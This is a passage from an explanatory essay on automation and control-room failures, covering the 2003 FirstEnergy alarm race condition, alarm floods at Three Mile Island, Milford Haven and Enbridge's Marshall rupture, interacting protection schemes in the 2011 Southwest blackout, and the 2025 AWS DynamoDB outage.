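| 15:08 | The primary server restarts with the alarms still frozen | Nobody knows about the alarms |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper trips | A tree-trimming crew that sees it happen |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips and stays out | AEP, which calls at 15:45 |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating | Both groups |

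The first row includes "probably" because one operator's log has an entry for 14:14 about the loss of alarms. He may have written it later, and the Task Force found no sign that he told anyone before 15:42 that afternoon.

When the primary server failed, its programs moved automatically to the backup, including the alarm program, which was still stuck. The backup failed 13 minutes later. A spare server is good protection against a broken computer, but here the transfer copied the problem to the spare.

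The computer staff then restarted the primary server. Its startup checks correctly showed that all the expected programs were running, but the alarm program was not processing any alarms. The staff thought they had fixed the server and didn't ask the control room whether the alarms had come back.

In the control room, pens on paper charts recorded quantities such as the load on two of the lines. While both servers were down, the paper kept moving and the pens drew flat lines at the last valid value. As with the stuck level sensor, a frozen reading looked just like a steady one. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines, although a note in its report mentions a telephone conversation at 15:01 about "flatlining". The operators' screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds, but during the double server failure a refresh could take up to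 59 seconds.

FirstEnergy's operators also received warnings by telephone. When AEP asked about the first Star–South Canton trip, FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had seen nothing. The operators discussed the call among themselves at 14:51, with some concern, but did not pursue it. At 15:19, AEP called again and said its substation equipment confirmed the trip. The operator repeated that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its own recordings as a "fluke".

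By 15:35 power plants and other control centres were reporting voltage spikes and "bumps", and FirstEnergy's operators suspected a fault on somebody else's system. At 15:42, one of them told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." They discussed a cold reboot, which means shutting down and restarting every computer in the system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have even less information until the reboot finished.

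At 16:05:57 a fourth major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected under heavy load, and lines and generators across the region began to trip. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down.

### The estimator that someone forgot to switch back on

MISO should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, but its own tools were down for most of the afternoon. Its state estimator, which fills gaps in the readings, produced a bad result at about 12:15. An analyst traced the error to an out-of-service line that the model still listed as in service. To work on the problem, he turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, which was normal procedure. He got a good result at 13:00 but forgot to turn the trigger back on before going to lunch.

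Nobody noticed that the trigger was off until about 14:40, when the estimator had missed some 20 scheduled runs. An engineer switched it back on, but the estimator still failed because a tree had knocked out another line at 14:02 and the model didn't include that change either. The engineer suspected the right line, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him that it was in service. A telephone call to the neighbouring coordinator at 15:29 finally confirmed that the line was out. The estimator and the contingency analysis that depends on it returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

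MISO considered both tools still under development, which may be why nobody was watching them closely. It also received signals from FirstEnergy's breakers, but its alarm display showed only which breaker had opened, so an operator had to look up its line. MISO staff discovered the Harding–Chamberlin trip that evening when they went through the log.

### How the alarm program got stuck

FirstEnergy's analysis found that the alarm program had stalled while processing one event. New readings piled up and overflowed the memory set aside for them. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, GE manager Mike Unum attributes the stall to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of two or more processes. Software normally lets only one process write to a data structure at a time, but a coding error let two write to the same one at once. The damaged data then sent the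 alarm program into an infinite loop.

An invented example shows how two processes can do this. Suppose the program keeps alarms in numbered slots, each with a link to the next one, and slot 6 holds the latest alarm. To add an alarm, a process finds an empty slot, writes the alarm there, links the current last slot to it, and records the new slot as the last. Now two processes, A and B, each try to add an alarm:

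1. A looks for an empty slot and finds slot 7.
2. B looks before A has written anything, and also finds slot 7.
3. A writes its alarm in slot 7, links slot 6 to slot 7, and records slot 7 as the last.
4. B writes its own alarm over A's and then links the last slot to slot 7. But the last slot is now slot 7, so it links to itself.

One alarm has disappeared. The program that reads the list goes from slot 6 to slot 7, but slot 7 links back to itself, so the program keeps rereading it until somebody stops it and never reaches any later alarm.

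Each process follows the same four steps, and the list is correct if either process finishes before the other starts. But two sequences of four steps can interleave in 70 different orders, and only two of those orders have one process finishing before the other starts. With 20 steps each, there are about 138 billion orders. Many are harmless, and programmers can rule out the dangerous ones with a lock that makes one process wait. If the lock has a mistake in it, a person who reads either process alone may see nothing wrong.

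The drain-pump rule can't fail this way, because its PLC runs its lines one at a time in a fixed order. The alarm program's behaviour depended on timing, which neither the code nor an ordinary record of its inputs shows.

### Eight weeks to find the fault

FirstEnergy announced within three days of the blackout that its alarm system had not been working (Shepard, 2003, *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*). Finding out why took about eight weeks. According to The Register, half a dozen GE employees worked on the problem with FirstEnergy and outside consultants, sometimes into the early hours. XA/21 contained four million lines of code, about a million of them in the alarm software. Six people working for eight weeks have 48 working weeks in total, which is not enough time to read a million lines once at ten seconds a line.

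The team eventually reproduced the crash in GE's laboratory in Florida by feeding alarms to the program and inserting delays in its code. The fault could occur only within a window of milliseconds, which the delays widened. Widening a one-millisecond window to a second, for example, makes a collision between the two processes roughly a thousand times more likely.

Unum said that GE's customers had run XA/21 for more than three million hours without triggering the fault, and that he was not sure more testing would have found it. If every hour carried the same risk, three million hours without a failure would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about one per million hours. At that rate, a single utility would wait an average of 114 years for a failure. But GE's more than 100 customers together ran the software for at least 876,000 hours a year, so the record is also consistent with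 a failure at one of them about every 14 months.

The hours were probably not equally risky, either. Unum attributed the collision to an unusual combination of events and alarm conditions on the grid. Quiet hours may therefore be weak evidence of how the alarm software will behave when several things go wrong together, which is when operators need it most.

An expert at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, agreed with Unum that some faults will escape any amount of testing. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed software makers for neglecting a large body of research on how to build critical systems. Both could be right, because testing is unlikely to trigger a fault that occurs only when two processes write to the same data within milliseconds of each other, and careful design can prevent such simultaneous writes. But Neumann did not show that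 any particular method would have caught this fault.

GE sent a fix to every XA/21 customer that autumn, including those without a support contract. FirstEnergy was not running the latest release, but an upgrade probably wouldn't have removed the fault, since GE discovered it only after the blackout.

### The five questions at three o'clock

Apart from the alarms, FirstEnergy's energy management system mostly kept working. It collected valid readings, carried commands to the field, and sent accurate data to AEP and MISO. An operator who opened the right display could therefore have seen what any line was doing, though with some delay while the servers were down. Predicting what the grid would do next required a contingency analysis. FirstEnergy had software for this, but its staff had to run or consult it themselves, and nobody did that afternoon.

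The operators knew much less about the alarm software. They didn't know it was caught in a loop, and nobody could have told them why it was. They expected it to sound an alarm when the next line tripped, and the computer staff expected the same after the 15:08 restart. Both groups were wrong because they had assumed the software was working.

The operators may have been able to find out whether their alarms were working. A working alarm system is silent on a calm day, so the silence at 14:20 gave them no reason for doubt. But at 14:32 AEP called about a trip that should have appeared in FirstEnergy's log, and by 15:19 AEP had confirmed the trip at the substation. After 15:05, the screens would also have shown Harding–Chamberlin's breakers open with no matching alarm. The operators did not suspect the alarms, but if they had, they could have checked them in a few minutes, for example by setting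 a limit just below a current reading to see whether an alarm appeared.

Anyone in the control room could have discovered that the alarms had stopped working, but only GE could discover why. How long such a diagnosis takes will matter when comparing old code with learned controllers. FirstEnergy restored the alarms with a cold reboot early the next morning, without needing to know the cause.

### Opaque code or a failure to check

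A critic of old software could argue that FirstEnergy's operators were victims of a program that nobody understood. The million lines of code, the eight weeks and the need for artificial delays support this view. A FirstEnergy spokesman told The Register that the fault was "deeply embedded", and the company's computer staff said they did not recognise this kind of failure or know how to correct it.

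In a February statement, GE Energy (2004) objected strongly to claims that its software had caused the blackout. It conceded that the program had not triggered the alarms, but said that operators at monitoring points had access to accurate information. GE had an obvious interest in saying so, although the Task Force agrees that valid data remained available. But without alarms, operators would have had to search many displays repeatedly for a change that might not be there.

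GE is on firmer ground in saying that the software did not cause the blackout by itself. The Task Force sorts the causes into four groups:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to low voltage.
- FirstEnergy did not recognise that its grid was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its lines.
- The regional coordinators did not provide effective support in real time.

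The three lines each hit a tree and tripped at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. If FirstEnergy had cut the trees, its operators might have spent the afternoon without alarms and without a blackout. The operators were also poorly trained. They had learned on the job, without a simulator, and had never handled a major disturbance. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the one responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the others.

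The alarm failure belongs in the second group. There, the Task Force criticises FirstEnergy for having no procedure to keep operators informed about the state of their tools, or to test those tools properly after a repair. The Task Force does not list the coding error separately. Staff had good reason to expect trouble because the alarms had failed before in other ways. One employee told investigators that it was "not unusual for alarms to fail" and that this failure had not surprised him.

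FirstEnergy's engineers would probably have missed the fault even if they had been free to read the whole alarm program for years, since GE's own staff took eight weeks to find it after they knew there was something to look for. But if the computer staff had telephoned the control room when the backup server failed at 14:54, the operators would have known, 11 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, that they had no alarms. The staff could have made that call without understanding the loop, because losing both servers meant losing the alarms whatever the cause.

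So the failure to check did more harm that afternoon than the obscurity of the code. This judgement relies on hindsight, and AEP also dismissed good evidence even though its alarms were working. The obscurity still mattered, because staff who understood the fault would not have trusted the restart at 15:08.

The two problems can also reinforce each other. The Task Force found that some grid companies regarded their energy management systems as "black box" technology and therefore left them off the list of systems to assess for risk. The companies' lack of understanding was a good reason to test these systems more often.

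### Whether a watchdog would have been enough

Engineers commonly guard against a stuck program with a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm unless the program regularly resets it. An alarm system can warn of its own failure in a similar way, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning.

A watchdog that only checked whether the alarm program was running would have found no fault all afternoon, just as the startup checks found none at 15:08. A watchdog timer that the program reset after each completed event would have caught the loop, though it would also need dummy events to avoid false warnings in quiet periods. The most direct check is to send a test alarm through the whole system every minute and warn the operators if it doesn't reach their screens. This would detect almost any fault along the way, including ones nobody has anticipated, and requires no knowledge of the code.

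The warning also has to reach the operators. FirstEnergy's automatic pages all went to the computer staff, so a watchdog connected to the same pagers could have sent one more page without alerting the operators. Putting the warning on the operators' screens also has a drawback, because control rooms already get too many alarms at once.

With a test alarm every minute, the operators could have known by about 14:16 that they needed to monitor the grid manually, almost 50 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped and about 110 minutes before Sammis–Star did. They would probably have taken AEP's calls more seriously and might have asked AEP and MISO to watch their lines for them.

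But the operators would still have had to act. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand in the Cleveland–Akron area before the Sammis–Star line tripped would have averted the blackout. An adviser to the chairman of the US energy regulator said the outage would then have been "a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The cut was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load at the time. The company had no automatic scheme for making it and few breakers that operators could use to disconnect customers remotely.

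The operators learned that the alarms had failed with 24 minutes left to act, but they did not cut demand or declare an emergency. This is some evidence that a watchdog alone would not have been enough, although operators who discover such a failure during a crisis are in a much worse position than they would be in normal conditions. Afterwards, NERC required FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 MW within ten minutes and to give its operators at least five days of emergency training with realistic simulations. The Task Force added that computer staff should not alter the effectiveness of monitoring tools without the knowledge and consent of the people who use them.

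It also recommended yearly independent tests of energy management and SCADA systems. These tests could find a missing watchdog or a badly chosen alarm limit, but they would be unlikely to catch a collision that lasts milliseconds. A test alarm every minute shows that alarms can reach the operators, but not that the limit on a particular line is correct or that the operators will know what to do when an alarm sounds.

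## Alarms that sound and are misread

FirstEnergy's operators missed the failing lines because their alarms had stopped. Operators at a nuclear plant, an oil refinery and a pipeline control centre had plenty of working alarms and still misjudged what was happening, partly because of how engineers write alarm rules.

### Limit, deadband and priority

An engineer who adds a high-level alarm to the drain-pump tank has three main choices to make. The limit is the reading that turns the alarm on, say 90%. The deadband is how far the reading must fall before the alarm turns off again, say two points. The priority is a label such as "high" or "low", which usually determines the alarm's colour, its sound and its place in the list. With those numbers, the rule is:

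ALARM = LEVEL > 90 or (ALARM and LEVEL > 88)

ALARM appears on both sides for the same reason as the pump's RUN. With the deadband, the operator gets one alarm even if ripples in a full tank keep carrying the reading across 90%. Without it, the ripples could set off an alarm every five seconds, or 12 a minute. But a very wide deadband keeps the alarm lit long after the water has dropped, and operators get used to lit alarms. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

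Engineers choose these values in advance, usually for one alarm at a time, but a fault usually affects more than one reading. Suppose a power cut stops the pumps at 20 stations. Each station reports lost power, a stopped pump, low flow and, a little later, a high level, so one fault sets off 80 alarms. All 80 are correct, but the operator has to work out the cause from them. If the control server polls the stations in turn, the alarms may also appear on the screen in polling order instead of the order in which the events happened.

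Engineers use the term "alarm flood" for alarms arriving faster than an operator can handle them, and two widely used guidelines give limits. EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, sets the acceptable rate at about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and up to ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, defines a flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes for one operator. These are rules of thumb, since some alarms need more attention than others.

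### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island and a relief valve opened, as it should. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. An indicator light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission, the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it:

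LIGHT SHOWS CLOSED = CLOSE SIGNAL SENT

The light followed this rule correctly, but the operators read it as the position of the valve.

Emergency cooling came on automatically, and the operators cut it from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and had learned to keep the tank from filling up. A rising level there normally means the system has enough water, but with a valve open at the top of the tank, the level can rise while the reactor is losing water. The control room displayed pressure and temperature, but nothing on the panel showed that at those values the cooling water was turning to steam. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

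More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the minor ones. The printer that recorded them fell far behind and at one point jammed. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The plant's architect-engineer, Burns and Roe, had recognised during the design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but nobody solved the problem.

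The operators couldn't answer "What is it doing?" about the valve. Knowing the rule behind the light would have given them a reason to check the other readings, which they disregarded. That wouldn't necessarily have been enough, since they also needed to know why the level could rise during a leak. Some people in the industry did know this. The same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the leak ended after about 20 minutes when a second valve was closed. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what their operators should do.

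### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a control valve at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Liquid that should have left through the valve built up in the plant and eventually overfilled a drum meant to catch liquid before waste gas went to the flare. Hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

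The figure usually quoted for the last 11 minutes before the explosion is 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That rate gives 250 alarms in ten minutes, which is 25 times the ISA-18.2 threshold for an alarm flood. If two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would still have had more than 12 times that threshold. At ten seconds per alarm, one person would have needed about 46 minutes just to read them all.

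Here too the operators could not answer "What is it doing?", but reading the control program would probably not have helped. HSE's list also includes poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments, and reading a program that correctly displays a bad valve signal reveals no fault. Comparing how much liquid was entering and leaving each part of the plant could have exposed the blockage, but HSE says the control room's graphics lacked the necessary overviews of the process. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutting it down did not depend on finding the stuck valve.

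### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Enbridge's Line 6B, an oil pipeline in Michigan, did have a system that compared the oil going in with the oil coming out. The line ruptured near Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared within seconds in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, and a leak alarm followed within five minutes. The staff learned of the rupture 17 hours and 19 minutes after it happened, when a gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek. By then they had restarted the line twice, and a manager had approved a third attempt. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) estimates that the two restarts accounted for 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped.

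The leak alarms came from software that models the flow in the pipe and raises an alarm when the meters show less oil arriving than the model predicts. A pocket of vapour in the pipe can cause the same shortfall, because new oil has to fill the pocket before much reaches the far end. Pipeline staff call this column separation, and they blamed it for the alarms.

| Evidence | Column separation | Rupture | Line 6B |
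|---|---|---|---|
| Leak alarms during pumping | Yes | Yes | Many |
| Oil missing at the far end | Until the pocket fills | As long as pumping continues | In both restarts |
| Pressure after enough pumping | Recovers | Stays low | Never above 4 psi just downstream of the Marshall pumps |
| Usual location | High ground | Anywhere | Fairly flat ground |

Column separation differs most clearly from a rupture in that the vapour pocket eventually fills. Enbridge based a rule on this difference after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when its staff blamed alarms on column separation and faulty instruments and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. The company told operators to shut down a line if they couldn't explain or correct abnormal conditions within ten minutes.

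During the first restart in 2010, the staff pumped for about an hour. A shift lead was following a draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe, which he put at about 20 minutes. The operator reported pumping 396,000 gallons an hour, so 20 minutes would have supplied 132,000 gallons. The two restarts together pumped in about 683,000 gallons, more than five times as much.

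By the end of the first restart, the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons. At the reported rate, the pumps would have supplied that much in 11 minutes. Even if they had averaged half that rate, more than 60% of the oil would still have been missing. Under another Enbridge procedure, operators had to treat a gap of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

The staff had reason to distrust the leak software, because Enbridge's written guidance said, correctly, that it was unreliable during column separation. But a rupture also empties part of the pipe, and the software displays that empty space as column separation. So a large leak could produce the reading that led staff to ignore the leak alarm.

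The analyst responsible for the software told the shift lead that the alarm was "false", meaning that there was no leak. Under the guidance, he should have said only that the software was unreliable, which would have left open the possibility of a leak, and let the operator decide what to do. On the evening of the rupture, the operators had also been reassured when the leak alarm cleared, although these alarms always clear after a shutdown because the oil stops moving.

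Several people suspected a leak. The overnight operator told a colleague at Sarnia that the line had either drained or was leaking, and after the second attempt he said that it looked like a leak. The Sarnia operator said he had raised the same concern with the analyst, who dismissed it. In the morning, another operator found the large pressure drop in the records from the time of the shutdown. A shift lead then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think they should, partly because nobody had phoned about a smell, but residents had been calling the local emergency number about one since 9:25 the previous evening.

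The operators could see that the pressure in the line was almost zero, but they didn't know why. Knowing that a rupture also shows up as column separation would have helped them, and they didn't need to read the code to learn that. The analyst knew the software better than they did and still gave the wrong explanation. The NTSB blames inadequate training and poor teamwork, including a supervisor who deferred to the analyst. Canada's National Energy Board also found that Enbridge had not followed its approved procedures.

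### How many alarms are false

Kuprewicz, a safety expert, says in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that 99 out of 100 pipeline leak alarms are false. If so, an operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 99% of the time, and it makes sense to suspect column separation before a leak.

But that suspicion should weaken as evidence comes in. Suppose, for illustration, that the pressure fails to recover on time in 95% of ruptures and 5% of column separations. One failed restart is then 19 times as likely with a rupture, so it raises the odds of a rupture from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, or about 16%. Few people would keep pumping oil at that risk. If a second failure counts as independent evidence, the odds become 361 to 99, or about 78%. But the two failures may share a cause, such as a closed valve, so the second should count for less. Repeated leak alarms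 add much less, because a single vapour pocket can set off all of them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general reason why operators struggle at such moments. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use and are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need. An operator who has spent years watching a reliable system may therefore be out of practice when it fails and the task is harder than usual.

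Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms are wrong. She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator, may require the greatest investment in training. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that no one has foreseen.

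Much of this applies to Enbridge. Few of the people involved had experienced a rupture before. Operators practised leaks once a year on a simulator that had no leak alarms, so they learned to recognise leaks from pressure alone. The operator on duty when the pipeline ruptured had 29 years of experience but was requalifying after six months away.

But his mentor, who was working beside him and had 30 years of experience, also missed it. Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the staff were used to dismissing leak alarms. Analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about them per 12-hour shift in 2010, or very roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. One analyst said that three in five calls were due to column separation. The NTSB thinks this repeated experience affected the staff's ability to interpret the alarms from the rupture.

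Three Mile Island also complicates the case for keeping a human ready to intervene. The automatic system had started the right response, but the operators overrode it because they misunderstood the plant. More practice might have led them to leave it alone, but their practice in keeping the pressuriser from filling had taught them to intervene.

### Fewer alarms

The standard remedy for alarm floods is rationalisation, in which engineers and operators review the alarms one by one. For each, they ask what the operator should do, how much time there is, and what happens if nobody responds. They remove any alarm that requires no action from the operator, or turn it into a log entry. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94* lists similar lessons, including writing down the necessary response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what an operator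 can effectively monitor.

In the power-cut example, the review might replace the 20 lost-power alarms with one for the whole area, and suppress the "pump stopped" and "low flow" alarms while the power is off. The 20 high-level alarms would stay, because somebody may have to take a portable pump to each tank. That leaves 21 alarms instead of 80, and the high-level alarms would sound at different times if the tanks filled at different speeds.

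Suppression also adds rules that the operator has to know about. If the lost-power signal stays on after the power returns, the software will hide a real pump failure at any of the 20 stations, and the operator could misread the quieter screen as a sign that the pumps are working.

A fair test of whether an alarm review helps operators diagnose faults would put comparable crews through the same simulated faults, some with the old alarm list and some with the new one, and record how often and how quickly they found the cause. It should include faults the reviewers hadn't considered, to check whether the review removed useful clues. Counting alarms before and after the review is easier, but a lower count doesn't show that diagnosis has improved.

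The Enbridge case shows why the number of alarms alone can mislead. One alarm every ten minutes would add up to 72 in a 12-hour shift, and the analysts received about four calls at most. The operators also received other alarms, all with the same sound, and a distinct sound for leaks might have helped. But no sensible review would have removed the leak alarm, and Enbridge already had written procedures for responding to it.

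### Whether these are only bad displays

A control-room designer could fairly say that these accidents resulted from bad interfaces and had little to do with opacity. At Three Mile Island, a light connected to a sensor on the valve could have shown whether the valve was actually open. At Milford Haven, the operators needed better graphics and fewer alarms. Operators at both sites could have done without understanding a million lines of code, and engineers at the time could readily have made these changes.

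That is right about the remedies, but it doesn't show that the systems were clear to the people running them. A display that hides a valve's position can leave the operator as ignorant as an unreadable program would. At Milford Haven, the useful facts may all have been somewhere in the control room, but no one could find them with an alarm arriving every 2.4 seconds.

The objection is least convincing for Enbridge, where the displays showed the low pressure and the staff knew how little oil was arriving. But Enbridge is also the weakest example of opacity. The staff had hours to look at the pressure records, and the operator who did so the next morning soon found the drop. They could also have sent someone to Marshall, where the oil was visible on the ground. For most of those 17 hours, they could have found out why the pressure was low, but they didn't because they thought they already knew.

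## Interactions between automatic functions that nobody had traced

Enbridge's staff had hours to work out what was happening in one pipeline, but grid operators may have only seconds to diagnose a problem that may come from several automatic functions acting on one another. Each function can be documented, understood by its owner and have a record of working as designed, yet their combined effect can still surprise everyone because nobody has worked it out. The two drain pumps that shared a generator were a small example, but an engineer could find that fault by reading one program. In a large system, no single program contains all the functions, and they may belong to different companies.

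### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after Three Mile Island and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, he explains that two or more failures, perhaps small ones, can interact in ways that no designer anticipated, defeat the safeguards and mystify the operators.

Perrow thought that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to this. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes the book's definitions. Interactive complexity means that components can affect one another "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so a change in one directly affects the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because people usually have time to find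 a substitute teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so the reason for a failure is usually clear. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow wrote mainly about failures. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that components can also cause an accident when none of them has failed.

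Pilots face a smaller version of this problem, called an automation surprise, when the aircraft's automation acts, or fails to act, in a way the crew didn't expect. Woods and Sarter ultimately trace these surprises to the complexity of the whole system. Pilots at least sit in front of the automation, whereas some operators in the 2011 Southwest blackout had no display or alarm for the function that cut off their city.

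### Eleven minutes in the Southwest

On 8 September 2011, about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and Baja California lost power. The US energy regulator (FERC) and the grid standards body (NERC) reconstructed the blackout in *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012).

San Diego was importing power by two main routes, a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona and a group of five smaller lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a local utility, lay between them. That afternoon a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating some equipment, and the Arizona line tripped. The grid should have withstood the loss of any single line, and this one had tripped in July without causing a blackout. This time, the power it had been carrying shifted to the other routes and overloaded equipment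 there, which automatic protection then disconnected.

| Time | Automatic action | Current on the San Onofre lines afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Arizona line trips | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28 | Two Imperial transformers trip on overload | About 6,700 amps |
| 15:32:10 | A third Imperial transformer trips | About 7,200 amps |
| 15:35–15:37 | Transformers around Yuma trip | About 7,800 amps |
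| 15:37:55 | A line inside Imperial's network trips | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | A protection scheme stops generators in Mexico | 9,500 amps |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme opens the line it monitors | 8,700 amps |
| 15:38:21 | A separation scheme opens all five San Onofre lines | None |

San Diego was dark 17 seconds later. Two schemes had acted in the last half-minute. One monitored the S Line, which connects Imperial's network to San Diego's, and the other monitored the five lines from San Onofre. In the notation of the drain pump, and leaving out the delays, their rules were roughly:

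STOP GENERATORS = S LINE FLOW NORTH > 269 MW

OPEN S LINE = S LINE FLOW NORTH > 289 MW

SEPARATE SAN DIEGO = SAN ONOFRE CURRENT > 8,000 amps

An electrician could explain any of these rules in a minute. The third has no term in common with the other two, so comparing them would not reveal that they were connected through the grid. The Mexican generators had been supplying power from the south, and when they stopped, San Diego drew more from the north.

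FERC and NERC found that the S Line scheme "operated as designed". It was meant to keep a transformer at Imperial's El Centro substation from overloading, but when it operated, the transformer was at 38% of its normal rating and could have carried more than four times as much. The inquiry then simulated what would have happened if the scheme had acted differently.

| What the S Line scheme does | Current on the San Onofre lines | Separation scheme |
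|---|---|---|
| Stops the generators and opens the line | 8,700 amps | Operated |
| Does nothing | Above 8,000 amps | Would still operate |
| Only stops the generators | Above 8,000 amps | Would still operate |
| Only opens the line | About 7,730 amps | Might not operate |

An engineer who suspected the scheme was doing harm and switched it all off would not have prevented the blackout in San Diego. Switching off only the half that stopped the generators probably would have prevented it, although Imperial's own network would still have collapsed.

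Correcting a mistake could also make the combination worse. Imperial had meant to set the relay on its third transformer to trip at 120% of the normal rating, but accidentally set it at 207%. It corrected the setting after the blackout. FERC and NERC concluded that the correction raised the risk of another cascade, because the transformer would now trip sooner and leave operators less time to respond.

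As the frequency fell after the separation, the Mexican utility's automatic load shedding disconnected 512 MW of customers, as it should. But the utility's generators had their own low-frequency protection, which tripped about 590 MW of generation within a second or so. The utility therefore drew more power from San Diego than before.

### Who had studied the separation scheme

Nobody, including its owner, Southern California Edison, had studied how the San Onofre scheme would affect the wider grid. Edison had classified the scheme as a "safety net", a last resort against extreme events, and believed that such schemes did not need that kind of study. The scheme had never operated before. Edison had also not checked it against the controls of the San Onofre plant. When the lines opened, the plant's turbines sped up, which caused both reactors to shut down within seconds.

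No one was monitoring the 8,000-amp limit during the event. California's grid operator was watching a different limit on the same lines, 2,500 MW, and thought it had 30 minutes to get back below it. The separation scheme was set at about 3,100 MW and allowed no such delay. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected 240 MW of customers in about two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. Disconnecting them would have cut the current by roughly 620 amps, from the final 8,700 to about 8,080, which is still over the limit. That alone might not have been enough to prevent the separation, though the relay acts more slowly when the current is only just over its limit.

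Imperial's software had predicted part of this combination forty-four minutes before the Arizona line tripped. It calculated that losing one of the first two transformers would push the other past its trip point, but the operator wasn't watching the display, and its alarms made no sound. FERC and NERC mainly blame poor planning and poor awareness of neighbouring networks. By Perrow's standard, this was not the purest kind of system accident, in which nobody does anything seriously wrong.

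The inquiry also shows how much work it takes to trace such a combination. According to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, the review took eight months. That is acceptable for an inquiry, but the operators had 11 minutes. The investigators sent about 500 requests for data and had to put more than 100 events in order.

### A deleted address at Amazon

Newer automation may be no easier to follow than the grid's control schemes, which can be decades old. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had a long outage in October 2025 that began in software AWS wrote and ran itself. The outage affected services including Slack and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

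The fault was in the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database that many other services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the addresses of working machines. Those addresses change constantly, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner writes numbered plans that list which machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so updates continue if one copy fails.

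AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a race condition, the same type of fault as in FirstEnergy's alarm software. With invented plan numbers, it went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 10, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts applying it to a list of addresses. It runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans and reaches plan 50.
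3. Enactor B picks up plan 50, makes the same check, and quickly applies it everywhere.
4. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 50 with plan 10. It checked only at the start, so nothing stops it.
5. Enactor B finishes by deleting plans much older than its own. One of them is plan 10, which is now in use.

DynamoDB's main address then pointed to no machines. The missing plan also prevented any Enactor from applying a new one, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

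Checking a plan's age before applying it, retrying after a delay, and deleting old plans are all sensible rules. The outage required all three and an unlucky order of events. Rechecking the plan's age at each write would have prevented it, as would a rule against deleting a plan in use. One can fairly call the lack of these safeguards a bug, so the start of the outage is a less clear example of functions working as designed than the Southwest blackout is.

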